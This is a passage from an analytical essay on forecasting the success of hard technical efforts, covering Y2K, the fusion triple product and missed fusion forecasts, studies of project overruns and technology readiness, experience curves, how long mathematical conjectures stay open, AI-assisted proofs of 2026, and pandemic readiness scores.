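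Defenders of the effort reply that programmers found real faults, some of them serious. The first few faults were public. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its cash registers because the whole system crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Banks and benefit agencies ran large, old programs that constantly calculated with dates, and unrepaired versions went wrong in rehearsals.

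In February 2000 a special committee of the US Senate gave several reasons why countries that started Y2K repairs late had done well. Many depended less on computers, or used newer commercial software that the manufacturers had already repaired for every customer. They could also use what others had learnt. By 1999 engineers knew that most chips in industrial equipment did not use the date in a way that mattered, so a country that started then could go straight to the systems at risk. Some countries also did a great deal of work in the last few months. If this account is right, Italy got much of the benefit of American spending without paying for it.

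The quiet new year is weak evidence about whether repairs averted a real danger or the danger was exaggerated, because it fits both accounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quiet January was 80% likely if the bug was dangerous and the repairs were good, and 95% likely if the danger was exaggerated. Someone who began with even odds should then put the chance of exaggeration at only about 54%.

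The fact that countries that did little to prepare had few failures is better evidence that the danger was exaggerated. If the bug was dangerous and repairs made elsewhere didn't help these countries, they might have had only a 20% chance of escaping. The same person would now put the chance of exaggeration at 83%. But if shared software and late repairs gave these countries a 60% chance of escaping, that estimate falls to 61%. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much work done elsewhere protected them, which a comparison of national budgets can't show.

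A smelter in New Zealand is a rare case in which nobody had prepared. The programmers of its control computers had forgotten that 1996 was a leap year, and the computers all shut down at once at midnight on the year's 366th day. A smelter in Tasmania with the same software failed two hours later, at midnight local time. Staff had the New Zealand plant running again by the next afternoon, but some equipment had overheated, and repairs cost more than NZ$1 million.

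Both sides can cite this incident. The fault was trivial, and engineers fixed it within a day, as Quiggin would expect. But it was a common-cause failure that disabled every backup at once, and the Tasmanian plant got help from people who had just solved the same problem. If thousands of plants had failed on the same night, engineers would have had to choose which to help first.

Repair records would provide more useful evidence. Researchers could take a random sample of the faults that programmers fixed and judge how many would have stopped an essential service, how many would have corrupted data without anyone noticing, and how many would only have printed a wrong date. They could also compare similar organisations that ran the same old software but repaired it to different degrees, and follow them for a year instead of a week.

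The most direct test would be to run unrepaired copies of the programs with their clocks set forward and measure how long a small team took to get each one working. In 2000 organisations had little reason to do this, since their programs already worked, and many have since thrown the old code away. Such tests might show that the two sides are describing different spending. Repairing a national pension system was plausibly worth the money while auditing every office photocopier was not, and the evidence from low-spending countries is mainly about the second kind of spending.

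## Fusion energy

Fusion researchers can measure their progress about as directly as ozone scientists can. Since the 1950s, they have been able to combine three measurements from an experiment into one number that shows roughly how close the experiment is to releasing more energy than it takes in. Even so, their forecasts have been poor, and nobody has yet built a fusion power plant.

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as in the Sun. The easiest reaction to produce on Earth joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into helium and a fast neutron. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel usually has to be hotter than 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost their electrons. The plasma would cool at once if it touched a wall, so most machines hold it in place with magnets. The most successful design is the tokamak, a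 ring-shaped chamber that Soviet physicists developed.

### The triple product

An experiment's gain, Q, is the fusion energy it releases divided by the energy that goes into heating the fuel. The experiment breaks even when Q is 1. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out the conditions a plasma must meet to produce useful energy. The term "Lawson criterion" now usually refers to ignition, the point at which the plasma keeps itself hot (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021, *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*).

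A fusion plasma's gain, its fusion power divided by its heating power, depends on three quantities. The density, n, is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, T is the temperature, and the confinement time, τ, is roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if the heaters stopped. Nuclei have to meet in pairs to fuse, so fusion power is proportional to n² times a fusion rate that depends on T. The plasma's heat is proportional to n × T and leaks away over the time τ, so the heaters must supply power in proportion to n × T / τ. The gain is therefore proportional to n × τ × (fusion rate) / T. Between about 10 and 20 keV (120 to 230 million degrees), the fusion rate rises roughly with T², so the gain depends on n × T × τ, which physicists call the triple product.

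In February 1995 the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton held 6.6 × 10¹⁹ nuclei per cubic metre at 43 keV, with a confinement time of 0.28 seconds. Multiplying the three gives 7.9 × 10²⁰. A tokamak needs about 10²¹ to break even, so TFTR reached about 79% of the threshold.

That figure overstates TFTR's performance, because the threshold is for a plasma at about 20 keV, and heating the plasma much further adds little to the gain. The Joint European Torus (JET) in England had a triple product below 5 × 10²⁰ in its best shot of 1997 but reached a gain of 0.63, while TFTR never got above about 0.3. An American experiment called MagLIF has passed 10²¹, but at only 2.6 keV, far too cold to break even. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, therefore advise readers to check the temperature at which any claimed triple product was reached.

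### Fast progress, then a long pause

Wurzel and Hsu compiled published results from dozens of machines. The table gives some of their tokamak figures as a share of the breakeven threshold.

| Year | Tokamak | Triple product, as a share of 10²¹ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 0.002% |
| 1976 | PLT, Princeton | 0.3% |
| 1984 | Alcator C, MIT | 12% |
| 1991 | JET, England | 61% |
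| 1995 | TFTR, Princeton | 79% |
| 2021 | JET | 22% |
| 2023 | JET | 14% |
| 2039 (planned) | ITER, France | 740% |

From 1969 to 1995 the record rose about 40,000-fold, doubling about every 20 months. At that rate, tokamaks would have reached the value planned for ITER, a much larger international machine, around 2000. A presidential panel made a similar judgement in 1995. According to the American Institute of Physics, the panel cited a 100-million-fold rise in fusion power over 20 years and concluded that "only a rather modest further extension of this progress" would bring experiments into the range needed for ignition.

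No tokamak in the 2025 compilation has beaten TFTR's triple product. JET set records for the total energy from one experiment, with 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 in 2023, but at gains of only 0.33 and 0.37. Its staff were practicing long pulses to prepare for ITER and weren't trying to beat JET's earlier gain.

The numbers up to 1995 gave no sign that progress was about to stop. Much of that progress had come from building bigger machines. Governments had started TFTR, JET and their Japanese counterpart in the mid-1970s, so the records of the 1990s resulted from decisions made about twenty years earlier. In 1995 nobody was building the next machine, and this was a better indicator of future progress than the numbers were.

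### The 1976 plan

American officials once planned a series of larger machines. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) described five levels of effort, called Logics, and estimated when each would produce a demonstration power plant.

| Logic | Level of effort | Demonstration plant | Cost from 1978 until then (1978 dollars) |
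| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Research at an arbitrary budget | Possibly never | – |
| II | Moderate growth | 2005 | $16.2bn |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5bn |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8bn |
| V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1bn |

Logic II would have cost more in total than the faster Logics III and IV, because the government would have had to pay for research staff and laboratories for longer.

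Under Logic III, annual spending would have risen to nearly $900 million in 1988. Congress seemed willing to pay, and in 1980 it passed a law calling for a 20-year, $20 billion effort. But the energy crisis was ending, and the government never carried out the law, as Dean (2004) recalls in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*. The magnetic fusion budget shrank through the 1980s. Congress then cut it from $365 million in 1995 to $225 million in 1997. The 1997 budget was worth roughly $100 million in 1978 dollars, less than the programme had when the planners were writing. Congress also ordered TFTR to close, and the United States left the ITER project in 1998.

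Supporters of fusion therefore argue that the promise was conditional and that the government never met the condition. Paz-Soldan writes in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that the field had "sub-critical" funding for much of the time. Both writers have a stake in this explanation, because Paz-Soldan directs a fusion research centre and Dean chaired the committee that wrote the 1976 plan. But public budget figures support the claim that spending fell far short.

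A conditional forecast can still be useful when nobody meets the condition. Logic III required a large new tokamak to be running by 1985. The United States had not begun to build one by then, so anyone who checked could have ruled out the forecast date of 1998 thirteen years in advance.

### Whether money would have been enough

The planners acknowledged that their dates also depended on results in physics and engineering. Yet their pessimistic case for the tokamak under Logic III delayed the demonstration plant by only seven years, to 2005. Dean writes that plasma had proved much harder to contain than physicists hoped in the 1950s. *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009) disputes the claim, which it describes as standard teaching in physics departments, that no major obstacle remains if governments pay enough.

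No one can test whether a larger budget in the 1980s would have sped up fusion research, but two later projects got most of the money they needed. One was the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, which belongs to the American nuclear weapons programme. The programme kept funding NIF while the budget for magnetic fusion fell. NIF's lasers heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, and X-rays from the walls crush a capsule of deuterium and tritium so quickly that the fuel burns before it can fly apart. In 2004 Dean reported that NIF aimed to ignite a capsule around 2010. On 5 December 2022, NIF first produced more fusion energy than the laser delivered to the target, with a gain of 1.5. It reached this one step about twelve years late, even though it had a working laser and a determined sponsor.

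ITER has slipped even further. When seven partners signed the agreement in 2006, they expected to build it for about €5 billion and produce the first plasma in 2016. They now plan to begin research in 2034 and to use deuterium and tritium in 2039. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's share of the cost alone at €25.8 billion, €4.2 billion more than before. Inflation explains some of the increase. Many of the delays had little to do with plasma physics, such as those from repairing cracked cooling pipes and huge sections of the vessel that did not match their designs. Large projects of all kinds tend to overrun, so ITER's record is weaker evidence than NIF's that fusion itself was harder than physicists expected.

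More money in the 1980s would almost certainly have led to a machine like ITER sooner, but the experience of NIF and ITER suggests that the extra money would not have produced a power plant by 1998.

### Gain at the target and electricity from the plant

In the December 2022 shot, NIF's laser delivered about 2 megajoules to the target, which released about 3. But EnergyNow (2023) reports that the laser needed about 300 megajoules to produce its beam. The fusion energy was therefore about 1% of the energy the laser consumed, and a power plant would lose more than half of that fusion energy when converting heat into electricity.

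Later shots did better, and by May 2025 NIF had exceeded breakeven eight times, with a best gain of 4.13. That shot still released less than 9 megajoules, while the laser uses about 300. NIF's designers wanted to study nuclear weapons and had little reason to make the laser efficient.

Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical plant needs a gain of about 100 with lasers or 20 with magnets. Suppose a more efficient laser used 10 megajoules of electricity to produce each megajoule of light. At a gain of 100, the target would release 100 megajoules for each megajoule of light, which a plant could turn into about 40 megajoules of electricity. A quarter of that would power the laser, and the plant could sell the rest. At NIF's gain of 4.13, the same plant would generate less than 2 megajoules of electricity for every 10 it used. The plant's laser would also have to fire more than once a second.

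The triple product stopped being useful for NIF once its capsules ignited. Burning fuel blows itself apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time, so the shots with the highest gain have lower triple products than some weaker ones. An observer who kept tracking the triple product would have thought that NIF was getting worse. Researchers now compare these shots by gain.

### The record of forecasts

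Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that included estimates of how far off fusion was. They fitted a curve to the estimates for a demonstration plant and concluded that expectations had improved. The estimates look less encouraging when converted to calendar dates by adding each expected wait to the year of the estimate.

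| Year | Expected wait | Implied date of the first plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1993 | 19.3 years | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 years | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 years | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 years | 2041 |

If the forecasts had been consistent, the predicted wait for fusion power would have shortened by one year every year. In linear fits, it shortened by only about three months a year for a demonstration plant and five months a year for a commercial one, and even these trends could easily be due to chance. The implied date did hold steady between 2013 and 2023, which may mean that forecasters have become more realistic.

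I would not rely heavily on the study. It counts jokes as forecasts, including one writer's remark that fusion had been 50 years away "since I was a boy". Takeda is also chief strategist of a fusion start-up, as Gizmodo notes.

Private companies have missed their own dates too. *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (Manheimer, 2024) lists several examples: Helion expected to break even by 2017, Tri Alpha expected a working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020, and in 2014 Lockheed promised a prototype within five years. Congressional budget cuts don't explain these delays. Manheimer believes that all the start-ups will fail and chose the examples to make that point, so the list can't show how often companies miss their dates.

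### Late 2026

No magnetic fusion machine has yet broken even, and *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (Rafelski and Steinmetz, 2026) still lists JET's gain of 0.63 in 1997 as the record. The next attempt will probably come from SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts. Its stronger magnets allow it to be much smaller than ITER. The company once planned to start it in 2025, but Wurzel and Hsu now list it for 2027. In *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the company's blog, Shankland (2026) predicts that SPARC will be the second machine, after NIF, to achieve net fusion energy. The physics is plausible, but only a measured gain would confirm the prediction.

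Funding is no longer falling. Cumulative private investment in fusion grew from about $1 billion by 2020 to roughly $7 billion by 2024, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems raised another $1 billion in August 2026.

Workers at ITER installed the seventh of nine sections of the reactor's core in November, and Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the last two are due in spring or mid-2027. The sixth was installed almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), but that is relative to a revised schedule, and the original schedule would have had ITER running for a decade by now.

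The European Commission published its first fusion strategy on 2 December. The Commission aims to have rules, finance and suppliers in place by 2034 so that companies can build commercial plants. Feore points out that 2034 is not a target date for generating electricity.

### What the triple product leaves out

Observers can use the triple product to judge whether plasmas are improving and roughly how far they are from a given gain. Wurzel and Hsu treat gain as only one of three equally important requirements, alongside cost and public acceptance. Most private companies have chosen designs with lower triple products than the tokamak because they expect them to be cheaper or easier to sell. Ranking companies by triple product would therefore leave out the expected advantages that led them to choose these designs.

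The measure also does not account for fuel supply. Tritium decays with a half-life of about 12 years and hardly exists in nature. Rafelski and Steinmetz calculate that a plant supplying one gigawatt of electricity would burn about 160 kilograms of tritium a year, whereas JET kept a stock of 90 grams. A plant would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so the plant must lose very few neutrons unless other materials multiply them.

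Those neutrons also carry about 80% of the energy and damage whatever they hit. *Fusion breeding and pure fusion development perceptions and misperceptions* (2022) notes that no fusion machine has operated with the neutron load that a power plant's walls would have to withstand. Rafelski and Steinmetz consider capturing the neutrons' energy while breeding tritium harder than producing the plasma. They have a reason to stress the difficulty because they favour designs that produce few neutrons, but no experiment has yet disproved their view.

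These problems need their own measures, such as how many tritium nuclei a test system breeds for each one burnt, how long a reactor wall survives, and what the electricity would cost. Work on some of these problems is still at an early stage. In November 2026 the British government's fusion agency invited bids for contracts worth £138 million for its planned power plant. Nuclear-news' *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion programme* (2026) lists developing a tritium-breeding system among the contracts.

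## Statistical studies of projects, technologies and open problems

ITER is years late and billions over budget, but so are many railways and tunnels that needed no new science. Data on dozens or hundreds of efforts can show how much delay is ordinary and whether an early measurement predicted how each effort ended.

### Cost overruns and the reference class

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues studied 258 transport projects in 20 countries. They compared each project's inflation-adjusted final cost with its budget when the government decided to build.

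| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 30 |

*The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) cites these averages and puts the average overrun for Olympic Games at 156%.

Flyvbjerg turned such data into a method called reference-class forecasting. Planners find similar finished projects, see how far those went over budget, and adjust their own estimate by the same amount, whereas they usually just add up the expected cost of each part of a project. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes an early use of the method, for a planned tram line in Edinburgh with a basic estimate of £255 million. Half of comparable rail projects had overrun by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. The city therefore needed £357 million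 for an even chance of staying within budget, or £400 million for an 80% chance.

Nobody can check that forecast directly, because Edinburgh changed its plans and in 2014 opened a single shortened line for £776 million. *The Oxford Olympics Study* lists Britain, the Netherlands, Denmark, Switzerland and Hong Kong among the places that have used the method. Outside researchers have also tested it, including in a study of hydroelectric dams that *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) cites. Critics of the data include the construction researcher Peter Love, who argues that much of what Flyvbjerg counts as overrun comes from changes to a project after the first budget.

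A reference class gives a starting estimate, like the 30% chance of success in the invented example about funding and review, but it doesn't help predict which of two railways in the same class will do better. The choice of class also matters a great deal when nobody has done anything similar. In 1942, a forecaster would have reached very different estimates for the atomic bomb depending on whether they classed it with chemical plants or with untried weapons.

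A project can go far over budget and still succeed, as the Manhattan Project did. Almost every railway in Flyvbjerg's data eventually carried trains, so the data are better for judging whether an effort will be late than whether it will work.

### Technology readiness

Some studies have looked for features that separate good projects from bad ones within a class. The best-known candidate is the technology's maturity at the start, which NASA and the US Air Force rate on a scale of nine technology readiness levels. A new aircraft radio, for example, reaches level 3 when tests of separate elements, such as a circuit, support the idea. It reaches level 5 when hand-wired parts work together, level 7 when a near-final version works aboard a substitute aircraft, and level 9 after successful missions.

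In *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional auditor, applied the scale to 23 technologies. It asked managers how mature each technology had been when it was added to a product, then looked at how the products turned out.

| Product | Readiness of key technologies at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
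| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ford's Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT anti-tank weapon | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |

The pattern is striking, but it comes from only four products, so the effective sample is much smaller than 23. Both successes were commercial and both failures were military, so the type of customer predicts the results as well as readiness does. GAO chose the companies because they were known for developing products quickly. The managers gave their ratings afterwards, when they knew which technologies had caused trouble. GAO notes that changes in funding and scope contributed to the Comanche's problems.

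Two military programmes could have helped separate the effect of technological readiness from the effect of customer type. GAO praised the Virginia-class submarine and the Marines' new amphibious vehicle for maturing their key technologies first, and in 1999 both were within 15% of their cost and schedule estimates. The submarine entered service in 2004, but the Defense Department cancelled the amphibious vehicle in 2011 after spending about $3 billion on it.

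Technological readiness is still a useful indicator in larger samples. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) covers 62 weapon systems and reports that costs grew by 32.3% in programmes that began with immature technologies and by 2.6% in those that began with mature ones. Only 16% of the systems, or about ten, had fully mature technologies at the start, so the second figure is based on few cases. The most ambitious programmes are also the most likely to need immature technology, and ambition may itself cause overruns. A forecaster can use the indicator without knowing whether immaturity or ambition is responsible, but a manager who hopes to prevent overruns by waiting for the technology to mature needs to know.

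In *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (2007; journal version 2008), Dubos, Saleh and Braun found a similar pattern in 28 NASA programmes, where spacecraft with less mature technology at the start tended to fall further behind schedule. In *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (2011), Conrow disputed several of their claims about readiness and schedule risk.

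Dubos and colleagues used each spacecraft's average readiness level, which has no clear meaning because the levels are only a ranking. The step from 3 to 4 may take far more work than the step from 7 to 8. An average can also hide a component that is far behind the others. A spacecraft with five components at level 8 and one at level 2 has an average of 7, but it can't fly until the last component works.

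The Defense Department agreed with GAO in 1999 that it should mature technologies before starting programmes, but it often still doesn't. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered a fast-track process, meant to take no more than five years, with several immature technologies. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that nine such programmes have made only limited progress in maturing them. Judging how well initial readiness predicted progress would also require results from the other 22 programmes, which started with fewer immature technologies.

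In 1999, GAO attributed this behaviour to funding. Research laboratories seldom had the budget to take a technology past level 5, so its supporters had to get it into a weapon programme, which had a large budget. If officials made funding depend on the rating, these supporters would have a reason to inflate it.

### Cost performance early in a contract

Once a project has begun, an observer can use its accounts to estimate its final cost. Suppose a contractor has a $100 million contract, has finished work budgeted at $20 million, and has spent $25 million doing it. The cost performance index is the budgeted cost of the finished work divided by its actual cost, here 0.8. If the remaining work has the same index, the contract will cost $100 million divided by 0.8, or $125 million.

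Many handbooks state that the index barely changes once a contract is 20% complete. The idea became prominent after the Pentagon cancelled the Navy's A-12 bomber in January 1991. When the work was 48% complete, the A-12's index was 0.76, and the contractors would have needed an index of 1.22 on the remaining work to stay within budget. A Navy inquiry reported that in more than 400 programmes since 1977, the index had never improved significantly after the work was about 15% complete.

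In *Cost Performance Index Stability* (1993), Christensen and Heise tested the idea on 155 defence contracts. They called an index stable if its highest and lowest values from a given point onwards differed by less than 0.2. By this definition, 134 of the contracts (86%) were stable from the 20% point.

This definition of stability is generous. If the contractor in the example did the remaining $80 million of work exactly on budget, the final cost would be $105 million and the index would end at 0.95. The index would count as stable because it had moved by only 0.15, even though the predicted overrun of $25 million was five times the actual overrun.

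Petter, Ritschel and White (2015), in *Stability Properties in Department of Defense Contracts*, showed that the results depend heavily on how stability is defined. They tested the older definition and a stricter one that required the final index to be within 0.1 of its earlier value. They also describe a 2008 study by Henderson and Zwikael, who found that the rule failed for smaller civilian projects. Vuu, Ritschel and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing stability of estimates at completion for long duration development efforts*, studied military development work lasting at least five years.

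| Study | Sample | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christensen and Heise | 155 US defence contracts | Index varies by less than 0.2 | 86% stable from the 20% point |
| Petter and colleagues | 209 US defence contracts | Index varies by no more than 0.2 | 83% stable from the 20% point |
| Petter and colleagues | The same 209 | Final index within 0.1 | 56% stable from the 20% point, 81% from the 55% point |
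| Henderson and Zwikael | 45 computing and building projects in Britain, Israel and Australia | Final index within 0.1 | Often stable only after the 80% point |
| Vuu and colleagues | 27 long development programmes | Estimate within 10% of the final one | Stable from around the 70% point |

Long development programmes are the closest in this group to hard technical problems, and their cost estimates settle far later than the 20% point.

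The index is stable partly because it covers all the work so far, which means each new month changes it less. From the halfway point, it was stable in 153 of Christensen and Heise's 155 contracts, but performance kept fluctuating. When they calculated the index separately for each three-month period, it was stable in only ten contracts.

The direction of change is more useful, because the index usually got worse. It did so in 16 of the 18 contracts whose index first became stable at the 20% point. An early overrun is therefore good evidence that the final overrun will be at least as large, while being on budget early is weaker evidence that a project will finish on budget.

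Even these figures leave out many of the worst contracts. When a contract clearly can't meet its budget, the customer may approve a new budget, which restarts the index. Petter and colleagues removed 165 such contracts from an initial 822, as earlier researchers had done. They note that nobody can predict which contracts will need a new budget, so a manager at the 20% point doesn't know whether the statistics will apply to their contract.

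### Experience curves

Forecasters have done better with the cost of technologies already in production. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. This relationship is called an experience curve, or Wright's law. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, a product that costs $100 after the first 1,000 units will cost about $51 after 8,000, three doublings later.

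Moore's law originally described the number of components on a computer chip, but forecasters use its general form for any technology whose cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared these two rules and four others on 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available in an earlier year and comparing the forecast with what happened. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law produced the best forecasts, "but Moore's law is not far behind". In a later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law was again only slightly more accurate, and the two rules usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

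Forecasts of cost based on total production and forecasts based on time perform alike because production often grows exponentially. If total production doubles every three years, a 20% fall in cost per doubling is the same as a fall of about 7% a year. The data then can't show whether making more units causes the cost to fall or whether it would have fallen anyway, which a government would need to know when deciding whether to subsidise production.

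Hindcasting also shows how wrong such forecasts tend to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the cost of each of 53 technologies as a steady trend with random shocks. In the simplest version of their model, with independent shocks, the expected squared error (on a logarithmic scale) is

K² × (t + t²/m)

where K is the typical size of a year's shock, t is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from having misjudged the trend, and it grows faster. With five years of data, the typical error ten years ahead is five times the error one year ahead.

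This is stronger evidence of predictive validity than anything in the project studies, because the researchers tested the rules on data that the forecasts had not used. But it depends on a measure that keeps its meaning for decades, such as dollars per watt of solar panel. If researchers had tracked the price of a personal computer instead of the price of a calculation, they would have seen little progress between 1990 and 2020. A field that replaces its tests every few years has no long series of data on which to base a forecast.

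The method also covers only technologies that already work well enough for someone to make and sell them. The trend in solar prices could help predict when solar power would become cheaper than coal power, but nobody has sold electricity from fusion, so fusion has no price to extrapolate.

### How long conjectures stay open

In 2014 the research group AI Impacts listed mathematical conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the years they were proposed and settled, and it updated the list in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports that the share of conjectures still open fell roughly exponentially with age, with a half-life of 117 years.

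The researchers used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method doctors use to study survival. It counts a conjecture that is still open after 80 years as having lasted at least 80 years, instead of dropping it from the data. Looking only at solved conjectures would have made the typical wait for a solution seem too short.

A half-life of 117 years means that each conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being solved in any given year, or 6% in a decade. The chance doesn't depend on age, so a conjecture that has been open for two centuries is no more likely to be solved in the next year than a new one. If that is right, the time people have spent on a problem is useless as an indicator.

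Bergal warns that the list of conjectures is biased. People may remember an old conjecture better if someone solved it, and especially hard conjectures may be more famous. Mathematicians also answer many questions within a few months, and most of these never become well-known conjectures. Bergal suggests using the data as a rough starting estimate for open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that they resemble mathematics.

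### The proofs of 2026

The historical rate no longer held in 2026, when AI systems proved or refuted many statements that had been open for decades. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, sets a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and that their result was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

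Both are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, only one of which had been solved before. If each of the other six had an independent 0.6% chance of being solved each year, two or more would be solved in the same year about once in 1,900 years. But the chances were not independent, because mathematicians could use a single new tool on every problem at once. Data on past conjectures could not have revealed this, because the tool did not exist when those conjectures were settled.

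The number of people working on AI for mathematics would have been a poor early sign of the field's progress. Google DeepMind had tried to solve mathematical problems with AI since 2018, and François Charton, now at the company Axiom, since 2019. But Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes the field as niche in those years, with only a handful of people involved. A count of professionals would also have missed some later contributors, such as Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer support and became one of the most active commenters on a website about problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

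Total spending on AI was a better clue, since technology companies were already investing hundreds of billions of dollars. But most of that money went into general-purpose models, so an observer would have had to guess that they would become good at mathematics sooner than at many other things.

Results on increasingly difficult problems gave a clearer signal. In summer 2025, AI models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. They then began to help with Erdős problems, at first mostly through what Scientific American calls a souped-up literature search, but in at least two cases a model produced an original proof with little human input. In 2026, models solved over half of First Proof, a set of research-level problems, with varying amounts of human help. Someone who recorded which results were new proofs and which were rediscoveries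 would have had more than a year's warning.

The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes an old prediction by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that computers would completely revolutionise pure mathematical research "during the next century". He was right, but the prediction was too vague for anyone to know when to prepare.

### What exact checking contributed

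Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, the next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several separate checking programs.

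Human referees could not have checked the Riemann proof. Alpöge's attempt to write it out for human readers exceeded 250,000 pages, according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). Referees spent about four years on the long computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture that Thomas Hales submitted in 1998, and could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct.

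Lean also let anyone with enough computing power check the proof without trusting Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result. Exact checking helps in finding proofs as well, because a model can try thousands of arguments and discard the ones that fail, and developers can train models on the successes.

*AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) points out that people still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they care about. For the Riemann hypothesis this check is quick, because mathematicians agree on how to state it. Nobody has written down a theorem whose proof would show that an AI system is safe, so the successes of 2026 are much weaker evidence that AI can do reliable alignment research.

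### Efforts missing from the data

All these samples leave out efforts that were stopped early or never started. Flyvbjerg's overrun figures come from finished projects. Petter and colleagues included only contracts that were at least 85% complete. The 62 technologies had all reached production, and the conjectures were all well known enough to appear on Wikipedia.

Leaving cancelled projects out of a study can make a good indicator look weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 projects that start with immature technology go badly, compared with 20 of 100 that start with mature technology. If managers cancel 40 of the bad projects in the first group and none in the second, a researcher who studies only finished projects will find that 20 of 60 went badly in the first group, or 33% instead of the true 60%. The figure for the second group will still be 20%.

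Counting every cancellation as a failure would also be an error. Los Alamos was right to abandon the plutonium gun in July 1944. An organisation that manages several approaches well will cancel most of them, so researchers need to record both what happened to each project and whether the larger effort reached its goal. GAO's 2026 assessment lists three weapon programmes as terminated or about to be terminated, and by that standard they look like real failures. One of them, a control system for GPS satellites, had taken more than 13 years and $7 billion.

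Problems that nobody funded are harder to find because they leave few records. Without data on these problems, researchers can compare well-funded efforts with poorly funded ones, but can't tell how many neglected problems would have been solved with a modest budget. A funder could collect this evidence by keeping every proposal it receives, having reviewers rate each one for readiness and difficulty, choosing by lottery among those near the cut-off, and checking ten years later which problems had been solved.

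## Pandemic readiness scores tested by COVID-19

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from people who looked for signs of success after they knew how each effort had ended. The Global Health Security Index is an exception. Two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published it in October 2019, about two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases of COVID-19. The index scored 195 countries on how ready they were for an epidemic, and ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second.

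On 26 February 2020, President Trump held up the ranking at a press conference to show that the country was prepared. By the end of 2021, about 1.13 million more Americans had died than would have in normal times, according to *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022).

### How the index worked

The *Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019) contains 140 questions, most with yes-or-no answers so that different researchers would give the same score. Staff at the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, answered them using only public sources such as laws, official plans and international databases. On a question about vetting people who work with dangerous germs, for example, a country scored 3 if it required drug tests, background checks and psychological tests, but 1 if it required only one of them.

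The questions fall into six categories. A panel of experts chose each category's weight, and a country's overall score is the weighted average of its category scores.

| Category | Weight | United States | New Zealand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preventing outbreaks | 16.3% | 83.1 | 55.0 |
| Detecting and reporting them | 19.2% | 98.2 | 36.7 |
| Responding quickly | 19.2% | 79.7 | 58.1 |
| Health system | 16.7% | 73.8 | 45.2 |
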